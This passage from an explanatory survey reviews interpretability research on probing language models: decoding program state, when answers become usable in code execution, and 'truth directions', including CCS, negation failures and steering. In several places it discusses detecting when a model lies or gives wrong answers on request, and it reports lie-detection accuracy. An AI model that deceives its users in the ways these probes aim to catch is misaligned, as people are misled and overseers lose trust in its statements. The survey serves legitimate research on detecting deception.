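Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the state one and two commands ahead, and concluded that the model encodes what it intends to write. As a baseline, they calculated how often it would be correct to predict that the true current state would not change.

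| Predictor | One command ahead | Two commands ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| One-layer MLP | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| Two-layer MLP | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Copy of the true current state | 83.9% | 75.6% |

Copying the current state predicts the next state better than any probe does. Two commands ahead, only the two-layer probe beats copying, by 1.7 points. But copying has an advantage because it uses the true current state, which the best probe gets right only 82.3% of the time. If this probe reused its current-state answer as its prediction for the next state, it would be right about 0.82 × 0.84 = 69% of the time, ignoring wrong answers that happen to match the next state. It scored 79.2%, so the activations probably do contain some information about future states.

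That need not be a plan, however, because the prompt includes the output grids, which show where the robot must end up, and near the end of a program the future state is close to the output. In another experiment, Jin and Rinard blanked the output grids and made the model follow randomly generated programs. The two-layer probe's accuracy two commands ahead fell from 77.3% to 53.9%, though random commands are hard to predict anyway. Its accuracy for the state one command back fell only from 85.6% to 82.5%. The past state is therefore decodable without the outputs, while the evidence about future states depends on a setup where the prompt shows the goal.

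### A causal version of the control

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, worked out when a comparison between two sets of meanings is fair. Let M be the real meanings and M′ the new ones, and write acc(A, B) for a probe's accuracy when the language model has trained on programs with meanings A and the probe's labels follow meanings B. The contribution of what the model learned is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

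which is how much worse the probe would do on a model from the other world. Calculating it would require training a second language model. The control instead gives acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′), which needs only a second probe. This difference can't exceed the first one as long as

acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M)

so under this condition a positive result means that the language model contributed something. They also require that M′ be no harder than M for a model and probe that both learn M′. Shuffling the meanings of `move`, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` among themselves satisfies both conditions, they argue, because the programs use the three commands equally often and the two worlds are symmetric.

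By this standard, their first study had two faults. First, the full reassignment made the task harder, as described above. Second, the model wrote the programs itself, to produce output grids given in the prompt. Those grids show the results of the real commands, so even if the model's states only recorded the prompt, they would help a probe for the real meanings more than a probe for the new ones. In the new experiments, Jin and Rinard used random programs and replaced the output grids with copies of the inputs.

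The effect remained. For states after 6 to 10 commands, which had appeared as outputs in training, the one-layer and two-layer probes scored about 48% and 51%, and shuffling the three commands lowered these scores by about 12 and 15 points. For states after fewer or more commands, the probes scored about 52% and 58%, but shuffling lowered these scores by only about 4 and 7 points. Accuracy was therefore higher where the evidence of learning was weaker, as with the two layers of ELMo.

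Swapping only left and right had an effect of around zero. In the first study, the drop from that swap had already shrunk to at most 0.7 points once the outputs were blank, so the original 2.3 points may have come from the visible outputs. Jin and Rinard argue that one positive result from a fair comparison is enough and that a null result doesn't count against the model. This is reasonable here, since a mirrored path is easy to derive from the real one.

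The result does not show whether the model tracks the robot or only represents each command by its effect, for example with opposite vectors for the two turns. A probe could add up such vectors to get the robot's direction, though this would be much harder after a shuffle. Neither study edits the robot's position in the activations to see whether the model writes a program that suits the new position, so the evidence that the model uses this information is weaker than in Othello.

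### When an answer is available and when it is ready

In ordinary Python, a model may have to say what a variable holds at the end. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, studied when the answer appears inside the model and when the model can use it. They generated 24,300 short programs of six kinds, each with a single digit as its answer. A simplified example is:

```
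a, b = 2, 6
for i in range(4):
    a, b = b, a + 1
# The value of a is "
```

The pair (a, b) goes from (2, 6) to (6, 3), then (3, 7), (7, 4) and (4, 8), so the answer is 4. Chen and colleagues say the answer becomes available at the first layer where a linear probe correctly decodes it from the activation at the prompt's last token. The probe can output any digit or "none of these".

To test whether the rest of the model can use an available answer, they apply context-stripped decoding, a kind of activation patching:

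1. Run the model on the full prompt and save the activation at the last token after some layer.
2. Run it on the question line alone, without the program, and insert the saved activation at the same layer and at the last token.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the score of each digit.
4. Subtract the scores that the question line produces without any insertion, because it strongly favours the digit 1 by itself.

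The answer is ready at the first layer where both this method and the probe give the right digit. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the answer became ready on average 10.7 layers after it became available, or 38% of the model's depth. Across 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth.

The definitions guarantee part of this gap, because readiness also requires the probe to be right and so can never come before availability. When Chen and colleagues compared the two methods separately, the probe was right first, or at the same layer, in 74.2% of cases. A probe can also get the right digit by chance at an early layer, but when they required three correct layers in a row, the average gap was still about 10 layers.

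An early correct probe doesn't show that the model has executed the program, though. In the loop above, four rounds always add 2 to the starting value of `a`. A linear probe could learn this from its training programs and calculate the answer from the starting value, even if the model computed none of the intermediate pairs. Averaged over the 16 models, availability for loops came only 12% of the way through the network, which seems early for four rounds of updates. Reassigning the operations, as Jin and Rinard did, would test this explanation. The probes also test only for the final value, so they can't show whether the model ever represents (6, 3) or (3, 7).

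Readiness is limited in a different way, because context-stripped decoding removes the program, which later layers can still attend to in a normal run. Qwen still gave the right digit for 17.7% of the programs whose answers never became ready, compared with 10% for random guessing. But the method does not seem to depend much on the inserted prompt. When Chen and colleagues blocked attention from the question to the program after a chosen layer, instead of moving activations, accuracy followed almost the same curve (a correlation of 0.978).

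### Losing an answer that was there

For 31% of the loop programs, the answer became ready in Qwen but the final output was wrong. This excludes the 1.6% whose answer never became available. To test whether the earlier activation could still help, Chen and colleagues blended it into the activation two layers later, with a weight of 30%. This corrected 47.8% of such errors, averaged over the six kinds of program. It also made about 23% of the previously correct answers wrong.

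The later layers do not necessarily erase the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) explain why in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, using a simpler kind of state. Their prompts list pairs of words, such as "lock: balance", add distracting words and ask for the partner of one word, much as a program looks up the value of a variable. At the end of training, Pythia-1.4B got 272 of 400 such questions wrong, and a probe recovered the right word in 225 of these.

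Suppose the right answer Z is either 0 or 1, and the model gives the answer 0 a score of 0 and the answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0. But the second score is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, so the scores always determine the right answer. When Z is 1, the model ranks the options wrongly even though its scores still contain the information needed to answer correctly. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one decoder on Pythia's final activations and another on its scores for the candidate words. On the fully trained model's errors, they found no clear advantage for the decoder trained on activations.

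In a similar test, pushing the activation towards the probe's answer corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a push of the same size in a random direction corrected 21. The model can therefore use the right answer when the activation represents it strongly enough. Early in training, pushing towards the probe's answer corrected only 3 of 324 errors, fewer than the random push did.

### Loops and repeated lines

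Chen and colleagues also compared each loop with an unrolled version, which repeats the loop's body as many times as it would run. The two programs compute the same states, so any difference in the model must come from the surface form. The answer became available at about the same layer for both, but it became ready in 67% of the loops and 55% of the unrolled programs.

To look for the cause, they took 107 matched pairs in which each round updates two variables, as in the example above. Up to layer 21, Qwen processed both versions similarly. After that, the loop run shifted increasingly toward the correct digit, mainly because of what the late MLPs added. They then took 70 pairs in which Qwen had answered the unrolled version incorrectly and copied parts of the loop run into the unrolled run.

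| What they copied | Share of the score gap closed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs at layers 25 and 26 | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| MLP output at layer 26 | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| Attention output at layer 26 | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |
| MLP output at layer 26 from an unrelated program | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the loop's advantage comes from the late MLPs in this model and this kind of program. The score gaps support this, but the 13 corrected answers have no matching control, because they came from copying two layers and both controls copied only one. With one layer, the matched loop corrected one answer and the unrelated program corrected none.

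The two programs in a pair also have the same answer, while an unrelated program usually has a different one. The copied MLP outputs may therefore carry only the digit 4, not how `a` and `b` changed. Researchers could check this by copying from a program that also ends in 4 but computes it differently. If that worked equally well, the late MLPs would be outputting the answer, and researchers would have to look in earlier layers for the states that led to it.

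## Finding a direction that separates true from false statements

The truth of "Paris is in France" depends on facts outside the sentence, whereas a program's text determines the values of its variables. Several groups have looked for a "truth direction" in activation space that separates true statements from false ones.

### What a truth probe may be detecting

A probe that separates true from false statements may detect whether a statement in the input is true, whether the model's own answer is correct, or whether the model represents the statement as true. Suppose a model has learned from inaccurate text that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, and the model's answer to a question about the capital is incorrect, but a probe for what the model represents as true should mark the sentence as true. A second model may have learned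 that the capital is Canberra but answer "Sydney" because it was prompted to give a wrong answer. Its answer is also incorrect, although it represents the sentence as false.

Marks and Tegmark study only the truth of statements. By their definition, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value, and a model that gives a wrong answer on request is being compliant. Researchers can label statements and answers using an atlas or an answer key, but they have no labels for what a model takes to be true. Marks and Tegmark therefore use simple facts that their models very probably know. A statement's truth and the model's view of it then nearly always match, so the experiments cannot show which of the two a probe detects.

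### Training on labelled statements

The most direct method requires statements correctly labeled as true or false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took true statements from a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row. They ran the statements through Meta's OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b and trained an MLP probe with three hidden layers on the activation at the last token. They always tested the probe on a topic that was not in its training data.

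At the best layer, the probe was right 71% of the time for OPT and 83% for Llama-2. Its accuracy on Llama-2 ranged from 69% for elements to 92% for cities. The same kind of probe reached only 54% on BERT's activations, so a general-purpose encoding of the wording is not enough. Prompting OPT directly with a few labelled examples also gave 54%. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels and retrained the probe, it fitted 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, so it could memorise a little, but not enough to explain its accuracy.

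Testing a probe on a new topic rules out cues specific to one topic, such as the names of particular cities, but not cues that the topics share. In five of the six topics, a true statement joins two things that belong together and a false one joins two that do not, so a probe that detected how closely the two are associated would do well on all five.

Azaria and Mitchell also tested the probe on 245 statements generated by OPT, about half of them true. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, partly because the probe classified about 70% of the statements as true. Raising the threshold improved the best accuracy to 71%. They suspect that the probe classifies any plausible sentence as true, and OPT's sentences are plausible because it generated the most probable word at every step.

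The probe does more than measure a sentence's probability. OPT gives "The Earth is flat" a far higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", but the probe scores the first 0.03 and the second 0.62. A sentence's probability is a poor measure of how plausible its claim is, because it depends heavily on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. The probe could therefore still be detecting plausibility in a form that ignores length.

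### Contrast-consistent search

Labels can be wrong, and questions that nobody can answer have none. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs only pairs of opposite answers. They turn a question into two texts, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and save the activation at the end of each. To keep the probe from just detecting the last word, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" text's activation, and the average "No" activation from each "No" text's activation.

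Contrast-consistent search (CCS) then trains a linear probe to give the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. For each pair, the loss is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. Giving every statement a probability of 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term is smaller when the probabilities are more confident. The probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. The predicted answer is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ exceeds 0.5. The method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues score both readings and report the better one. The reported accuracy therefore can't be below 50%.

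CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten data sets and five models. Choosing the answer to which the model gives the higher probability, after correcting for a general preference for one answer, averaged 67.2%. Logistic regression with labels averaged 83.7%. When prompts to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed at about 83%. This is some evidence that CCS detects something other than the answer the model is about to give. The evidence comes largely from one model, because the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the others.

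### Why the loss does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that many other properties satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. Take any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it does not. Now set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is

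[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The resulting probe answers "yes" to every question about animals and "no" to every other question. The proof does not show that a linear probe can compute these values, or that training would find them. A linear probe would need a direction that represents whether the answer "Yes" or "No" matches the property, not just the property itself.

The experiments show that models contain such directions. Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each text. CCS no longer did better than chance at identifying whether a review was positive. They ran CCS from 50 random starting points, and many of the resulting probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

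In a more realistic version, each prompt stated that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes learned Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. When every prompt gave the same description of Alice's general views instead of her opinion of the review, almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on one class of texts. These results matter more than the one with random words, because a model trained on human writing may well represent what various people think. Farquhar and colleagues expect that future unsupervised methods will also struggle to separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

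Simpler methods that find the direction of greatest variation among the pairs behave much like CCS. A probe's result therefore seems to depend mainly on which feature is most prominent in the activations, and the consistency requirement adds little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts this diagnosis and changes the normalisation by sorting the pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. If all the "Banana" texts fall in one cluster, subtracting that cluster's averages removes the distracting difference along with the difference between the answers. This helps when the distraction forms its own cluster, but the most prominent remaining feature may still not be knowledge.

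### Probes that fail on the word "not"

In the most literal contrast pairs, only one sentence contains "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained CCS on such pairs with the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50–57%. At two of the three layers tested, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 or more and negated ones 0.04 or less, so it had learned to detect "not" despite the normalisation. These figures come from an MLP probe, which can use non-linear traces of negation that remain after subtracting an average.

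They also repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy on scientific facts.

| Layer of LLaMA | Affirmative facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

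For the last column, they added the affirmative versions of the test sentences and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data. The probes still did little better than guessing.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes found some property that correlates with truth in the training data, and they list candidates such as "true and contains no negation". That candidate does not fit their results. A probe for it would label every negated sentence false and be right about half the time, but these probes were wrong on well over half of the negated sentences. This pattern suggests a property that correlates positively with truth in affirmative sentences and negatively in negated ones.

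### Two dimensions instead of one

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains the reversal with two directions. The general direction separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they contain a negation. True statements lie on the positive side of the polarity-sensitive direction if they are affirmative and on the negative side if they are negated.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is the general direction and the second is the polarity-sensitive one. The four sentences about Paris could then have these activations:

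| Sentence | Truth | Activation | Score, affirmative probe | Score, combined probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 10 | 4 |
| Paris is in Australia | false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −4 |
| Paris is not in Australia | true | (1, −2) | −6 | 4 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −4 |

A mass-mean probe trained on the affirmative sentences uses the difference between the first two activations, (2, 4). It separates those two sentences, but it gives the true negated sentence a score of 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6 and the false one a score of 6. Training on only the negated sentences would give the direction (2, −4), which scores the false affirmative sentence above the true one. Adding the two directions gives (4, 0), which classifies all four sentences correctly.

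The probe reverses on negated statements because the second coordinate is larger than the first. If true affirmative statements were at (g, s) and true negated ones at (g, −s), the affirmative probe would give the true negated statements a score of 2(g² − s²), which is negative only when s exceeds g. If s were small, the same probe would also work on negated statements.

The second coordinate is positive for the two sentences that pair Paris with France and negative for the two that pair it with Australia. It could therefore measure how closely the names are associated rather than whether the sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as a feature of this kind.

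*Truth is Universal* reports the two-dimensional pattern in Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B and two versions of Llama-3-8B. A classifier that learns both directions from simple statements labeled 94% of simple statements correctly. In 52 scenarios that were more realistic, it detected a model's lies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. This tests the classifier on text the model wrote instead of statements supplied by researchers, though 52 scenarios are a small sample.

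In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether the general direction is a basic feature of the model or a mixture of several other features, in which case it might fail on new kinds of text. The reply was that this is possible, but that the direction still worked on new topics, new types of statement and statements ending in other punctuation marks.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found an even clearer reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction from affirmative facts had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, where 0 would be a complete reversal. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated facts. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, compared with −0.6 in the four-sentence example. If the two directions are equally long, −0.415 means that the polarity-sensitive part is about 1.6 times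 the size of the general part.

Vicidomini also took pairs of true and false sentences, some affirmative and some negated, and computed the direction along which the differences within pairs are largest. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general one. The reason can be seen in the four sentences, where the differences within pairs are (2, 4) and (2, −4), so their squares add up to 8 along the first coordinate and 32 along the second. A method without labels finds the direction with the larger sum, much as CCS found Alice's opinion.

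### Transfer and intervention in Llama-2

Marks and Tegmark built their data sets with the negation failure in mind. One data set contains statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", another gives English translations of Spanish words, and two compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Others add "not" or join two statements with "and" or "or". Training probes on statements and their opposites generally improved transfer to other data sets. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, every type of probe they tried was more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations after training only on the statements "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". These statements share almost no content words with the translations, so shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain the accuracy.

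To test whether the truth probes only detect plausible text, other probes were trained on text that makes no factual claim and ends in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on Spanish translations, where truth and the text's probability are strongly correlated (0.95), but worse than chance on some data sets where the correlation is negative, such as the negated translations (−0.89). The truth probes must therefore use more than the probability of the text.

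Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses the directions. Their prompts contain two labelled examples, a new Spanish translation and the words "This statement is:", after which the model writes TRUE or FALSE. They scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements gives the same probe score as the average activation for true statements. They then added the direction to a small group of activations around the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. Earlier patching experiments had shown that these activations affect the answer.

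Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The effect of making false statements look true is

(D for false statements after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. Each table cell gives this effect first, then the corresponding effect of making true statements look false.

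| Training data | Probe | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Mass-mean | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

The mass-mean direction had a larger effect than the logistic regression direction in 14 of 16 comparisons on factual training data, although both classified the translations about equally well. Classification accuracy was also a poor guide to the size of the effect when the training data changed. Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison were more accurate on the translations than probes trained on "larger than" alone, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the mass-mean effect fell from 0.71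 to 0.26.

The last row of the table weakens the case that the directions represent truth rather than plausibility. The directions in that row come from text without any factual claims, yet in the smaller model they make false statements look true almost as well as the directions from cities do. Marks and Tegmark point to the correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability in the translations. On this data set, moving an activation towards "true" should have much the same effect as moving it towards "plausible". Repeating the intervention on negated translations, where the correlation has the opposite sign, would distinguish truth from plausibility much better.

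### Cones of several directions

If adding one direction can change a model's verdict, others may do so as well. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for whole cones of them. They start from k vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. The cone contains every sum

λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With one vector the cone is a single direction, and with two it is a quarter of a plane.

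The researchers asked Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, chemical symbols and classes of animal. They trained the vectors that span each cone so that adding a vector would make the model answer "Yes" to false statements, projecting it out would make the model answer "No" to true ones, and neither change would affect how the model continues unrelated instructions. They then drew 64 random directions from inside each cone and measured how often these switched the answer.

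| Dimensions of the cone | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 45.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 67.2% | 100% | 98.6% | 53.7% | 100% |
| Four | 78.9% | 100% | 91.2% | 43.1% | 98.6% |
| Five | 65.3% | 100% | 100% | 27.1% | 97.3% |

The three larger models have at least five independent directions that control the answer almost completely. This is compatible with the two-dimensional account, which describes where true and false statements lie in normal runs. Yu and colleagues selected vectors for their effect on the output, and a model may respond to a change along a direction it does not normally use, as the subspace-patching illusion shows.

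The directions may also have little to do with truth. A vector that means "answer yes" would meet all three requirements, since adding it produces "Yes", removing it produces "No", and most unrelated instructions need neither answer. Asking the models whether each statement is false would test this. Adding a truth vector should then change the answer from "Yes" to "No", while adding a vector for answering yes should still push it to "Yes". Marks and Tegmark's directions are less open to this objection because they come from statements with no question attached.

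### Facts the model does not know

Vicidomini measures how much of the information about truth a single direction captures. He uses pairs of affirmative sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and records the activation at the full stop. He compares a single direction, computed from the activation differences within pairs, with a logistic probe that can use the whole activation. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

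| Facts | Single direction | Full linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts the model knows | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

CounterFact contains many obscure facts, and the model completed only 32% of a sample correctly. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Vicidomini concludes that the model represents truth mostly along one direction for facts it has learned and along more directions for facts it has not.

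A single direction and the full probe both do clearly worse on the less familiar facts, and the gap between them grows by only 0.011. We would expect both scores to fall if the probes detect what the model represents as true, because such probes cannot separate true from false statements about which the model has no information. The gap in the last row is much larger because that row mixes two kinds of material, which suggests that the model represents different kinds of fact along different directions.

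Vicidomini repeated the CounterFact test on 14 small models and reports that, within each model family, the gap shrinks as models recall more of the facts, but his figures include several exceptions. Granite's larger model recalls more of the sample than its smaller one (34% compared with 26%), but its gap is slightly wider. The chat version of Gemma-2-2B recalls slightly less than the base version, but its gap is much smaller (0.007 compared with 0.098). So although there is strong evidence that one direction predicts truth less accurately for unfamiliar facts, the evidence that their truth takes more directions is weak.

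### Choosing answers with a correctness direction

Some recent methods test whether an answer is correct instead of whether a statement is true. *LUMOS* (2026) adapts Azaria and Mitchell's classifier to multiple-choice questions by scoring the question together with each option and choosing the option with the highest score. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues use a simpler probe in *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026). For each of 50 questions, they take the activation after the right answer and subtract the average activation after the wrong ones. The mean of these 50 differences is the correctness direction, and the model's choice is the option whose activation has the largest dot product with it.

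Subtracting the wrong answers is essential. When Armstrong and colleagues instead subtracted the activation for the question without any answer, the resulting direction reflected the presence of an answer more than its quality. With Gemma-2-2B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options, using this direction to select answers gave 27.6% accuracy. The correctness direction gave 66.5%, compared with 44.4% for selecting the option to which the model assigns the highest probability.

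Across five models with up to 8 billion parameters, choosing answers with the correctness direction beat choosing the model's most probable option by 10 to 32 points on ARC-Challenge and by about 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. Both gains show that the activations contain information about the right option that the model's probabilities do not fully reflect, but that information may not be about truth. Armstrong and colleagues describe the TruthfulQA direction as separating calibrated answers from overconfident ones. If the right answers in that benchmark tend to be more cautiously worded, 50 examples may be enough to learn the difference in wording.

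The directions for different tasks were also nearly at right angles, with cosines mostly below 0.17 and never above 0.31. Armstrong and colleagues infer that models represent several separate notions of correctness. The results support this for ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. A direction from ARC-Challenge improved TruthfulQA scores by only 5 to 13 points in the three smaller models, far less than a direction from TruthfulQA itself. The ARC-Challenge direction lowered scores by 11 to 27 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most natural continuation of a text.

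The low cosines with MMLU, a collection of exam questions, are harder to interpret. The ARC-Challenge direction improved Qwen-2.5-1.5B's score on MMLU biology by 20 points, while a direction computed from MMLU's own small set of examples brought no improvement. A poorly estimated direction is nearly at right angles to almost any other, so the low cosines are weak evidence of whether the model treats correctness differently in the two tests.

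The method also depends on the format of the answers. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each trivia question and used the ARC-Challenge direction to pick one. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from taking the model's most probable answer. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have reached 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the difference between short multiple-choice options and full sentences, and suggest calibrating the direction on answers in the same format.

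## Whether truth directions follow truth or something correlated with it

A probe trained on true and false statements can learn any property that separates the true ones from the false ones. It may score "Paris is in France" above "Paris is in Australia" because Paris and France are associated, a cue that fails when the sentence contains "not". It may also be detecting that the text is likely, or that its wording is familiar from training. In a conversation, it may be detecting that the model's words match what the user expects, which is usually the truth.

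Researchers can tell whether a direction tracks truth or a correlated property only by testing it on cases where the two differ. For example, after several wrong answers in a row, the most likely next text can be another wrong answer. A statement full of typos can be true but unfamiliar. A user who has asked for a lie expects a false statement, such as "Paris is in Australia."

### Negation at different depths

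Many studies of truth directions analyse each model at only one or a few layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They looked most closely at Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

From layer 4 on, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities classified other such statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

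The two-dimensional account explains such reversals with a general truth direction and a polarity-sensitive one. Poulis and colleagues measured how much truth-related variation each direction explained. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more.

These shares fit the earlier formula, in which a probe trained on affirmative statements gives true negated statements a score of 2(g² − s²), where g is the size of the general part and s is the size of the polarity-sensitive part. If the measured shares are proportional to g² and s², then s is about twice g at layer 7, and the probe must classify negated statements backwards. At layer 12, g and s are equal, so the probe should be useless on negated statements. Once g is larger than s, the probe should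 work on both affirmative and negated statements.

*Truth is Universal* also analysed layer 12, but in the earlier Llama-3-8B. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. The two-dimensional account still explains why the early probes reverse, but the balance between its two directions depends on the layer.

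The early probes more likely detect a match between the city and the country than sentence polarity, which Poulis and colleagues also say they mainly capture. A detector of the word "not" could not separate true affirmative sentences from false ones. The model may retrieve the match first and combine it with "not" a few layers later, or the early layers may reflect only how often the two names occur together. Testing the probes on cities that are often mentioned with a country they are not in would help distinguish these possibilities.

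### Harder statements and direct questions

Poulis and colleagues also varied how many steps it takes to check a statement. Some statements give the number of cities in a list that are in a certain country, and others are equations such as "37 + 15 = 52". True and false statements about two cities separated as early as simple facts did, probably because the model can check each city without counting. With three or more cities, they separated later and less well. Equations also separated late.

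At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and combined facts about cities. This is good evidence for a shared representation of truth, because the equations and the facts about cities have almost no vocabulary in common, and equations don't involve matching one name to another. But probes trained on equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82.

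The gap between 0.57 and 0.82 shows that the activations contain some information about correctness that the simpler probe misses. The low scores are harder to interpret, because the more difficult statements are also longer and because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions. If a model cannot count the cities, it has no representation of the statement's truth for a probe to detect.

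In another experiment, each statement came after "Is the following correct?" and before "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions found with this added text were almost at right angles to those found without it, but probes trained on sums transferred better to facts. Their average AUROC rose to 1.0 for probes trained on one operation and to 0.96 for those trained on two, which had transferred poorly without the question.

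The word "Answer:" seems to matter as much as the question. Without it, the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. When "Answer:" was kept but a meaningless sentence replaced the question, the directions changed somewhat, but transfer did not improve. When the prompt contains both the question and "Answer:", the model is about to write "yes" or "no". As with the cones of directions, the probes may therefore be detecting the coming "yes" rather than a more general representation of truth.

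### Familiar and unfamiliar wording

If a probe fails on altered text, the activations may no longer separate true statements from false ones, or they may separate them along a different direction. To distinguish these cases, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, retrained their probes after every alteration. They tested ten models on Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements and three question-and-answer datasets. They altered the text by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, machine-translating it into French or Spanish, or negating it.

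They measured how unusual each altered data set was by its average perplexity. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N, this is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. On the original simple statements, Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 by every method. Haller and colleagues then fitted a line to the AUROCs of the altered data sets, with perplexity as the predictor. The table gives the slopes, and a more negative slope means that AUROC fell faster as perplexity rose. For the last column, the researchers asked the model whether each statement was correct and used the probability of its answer.

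| Model and data | Linear probe | MLP probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple statements | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
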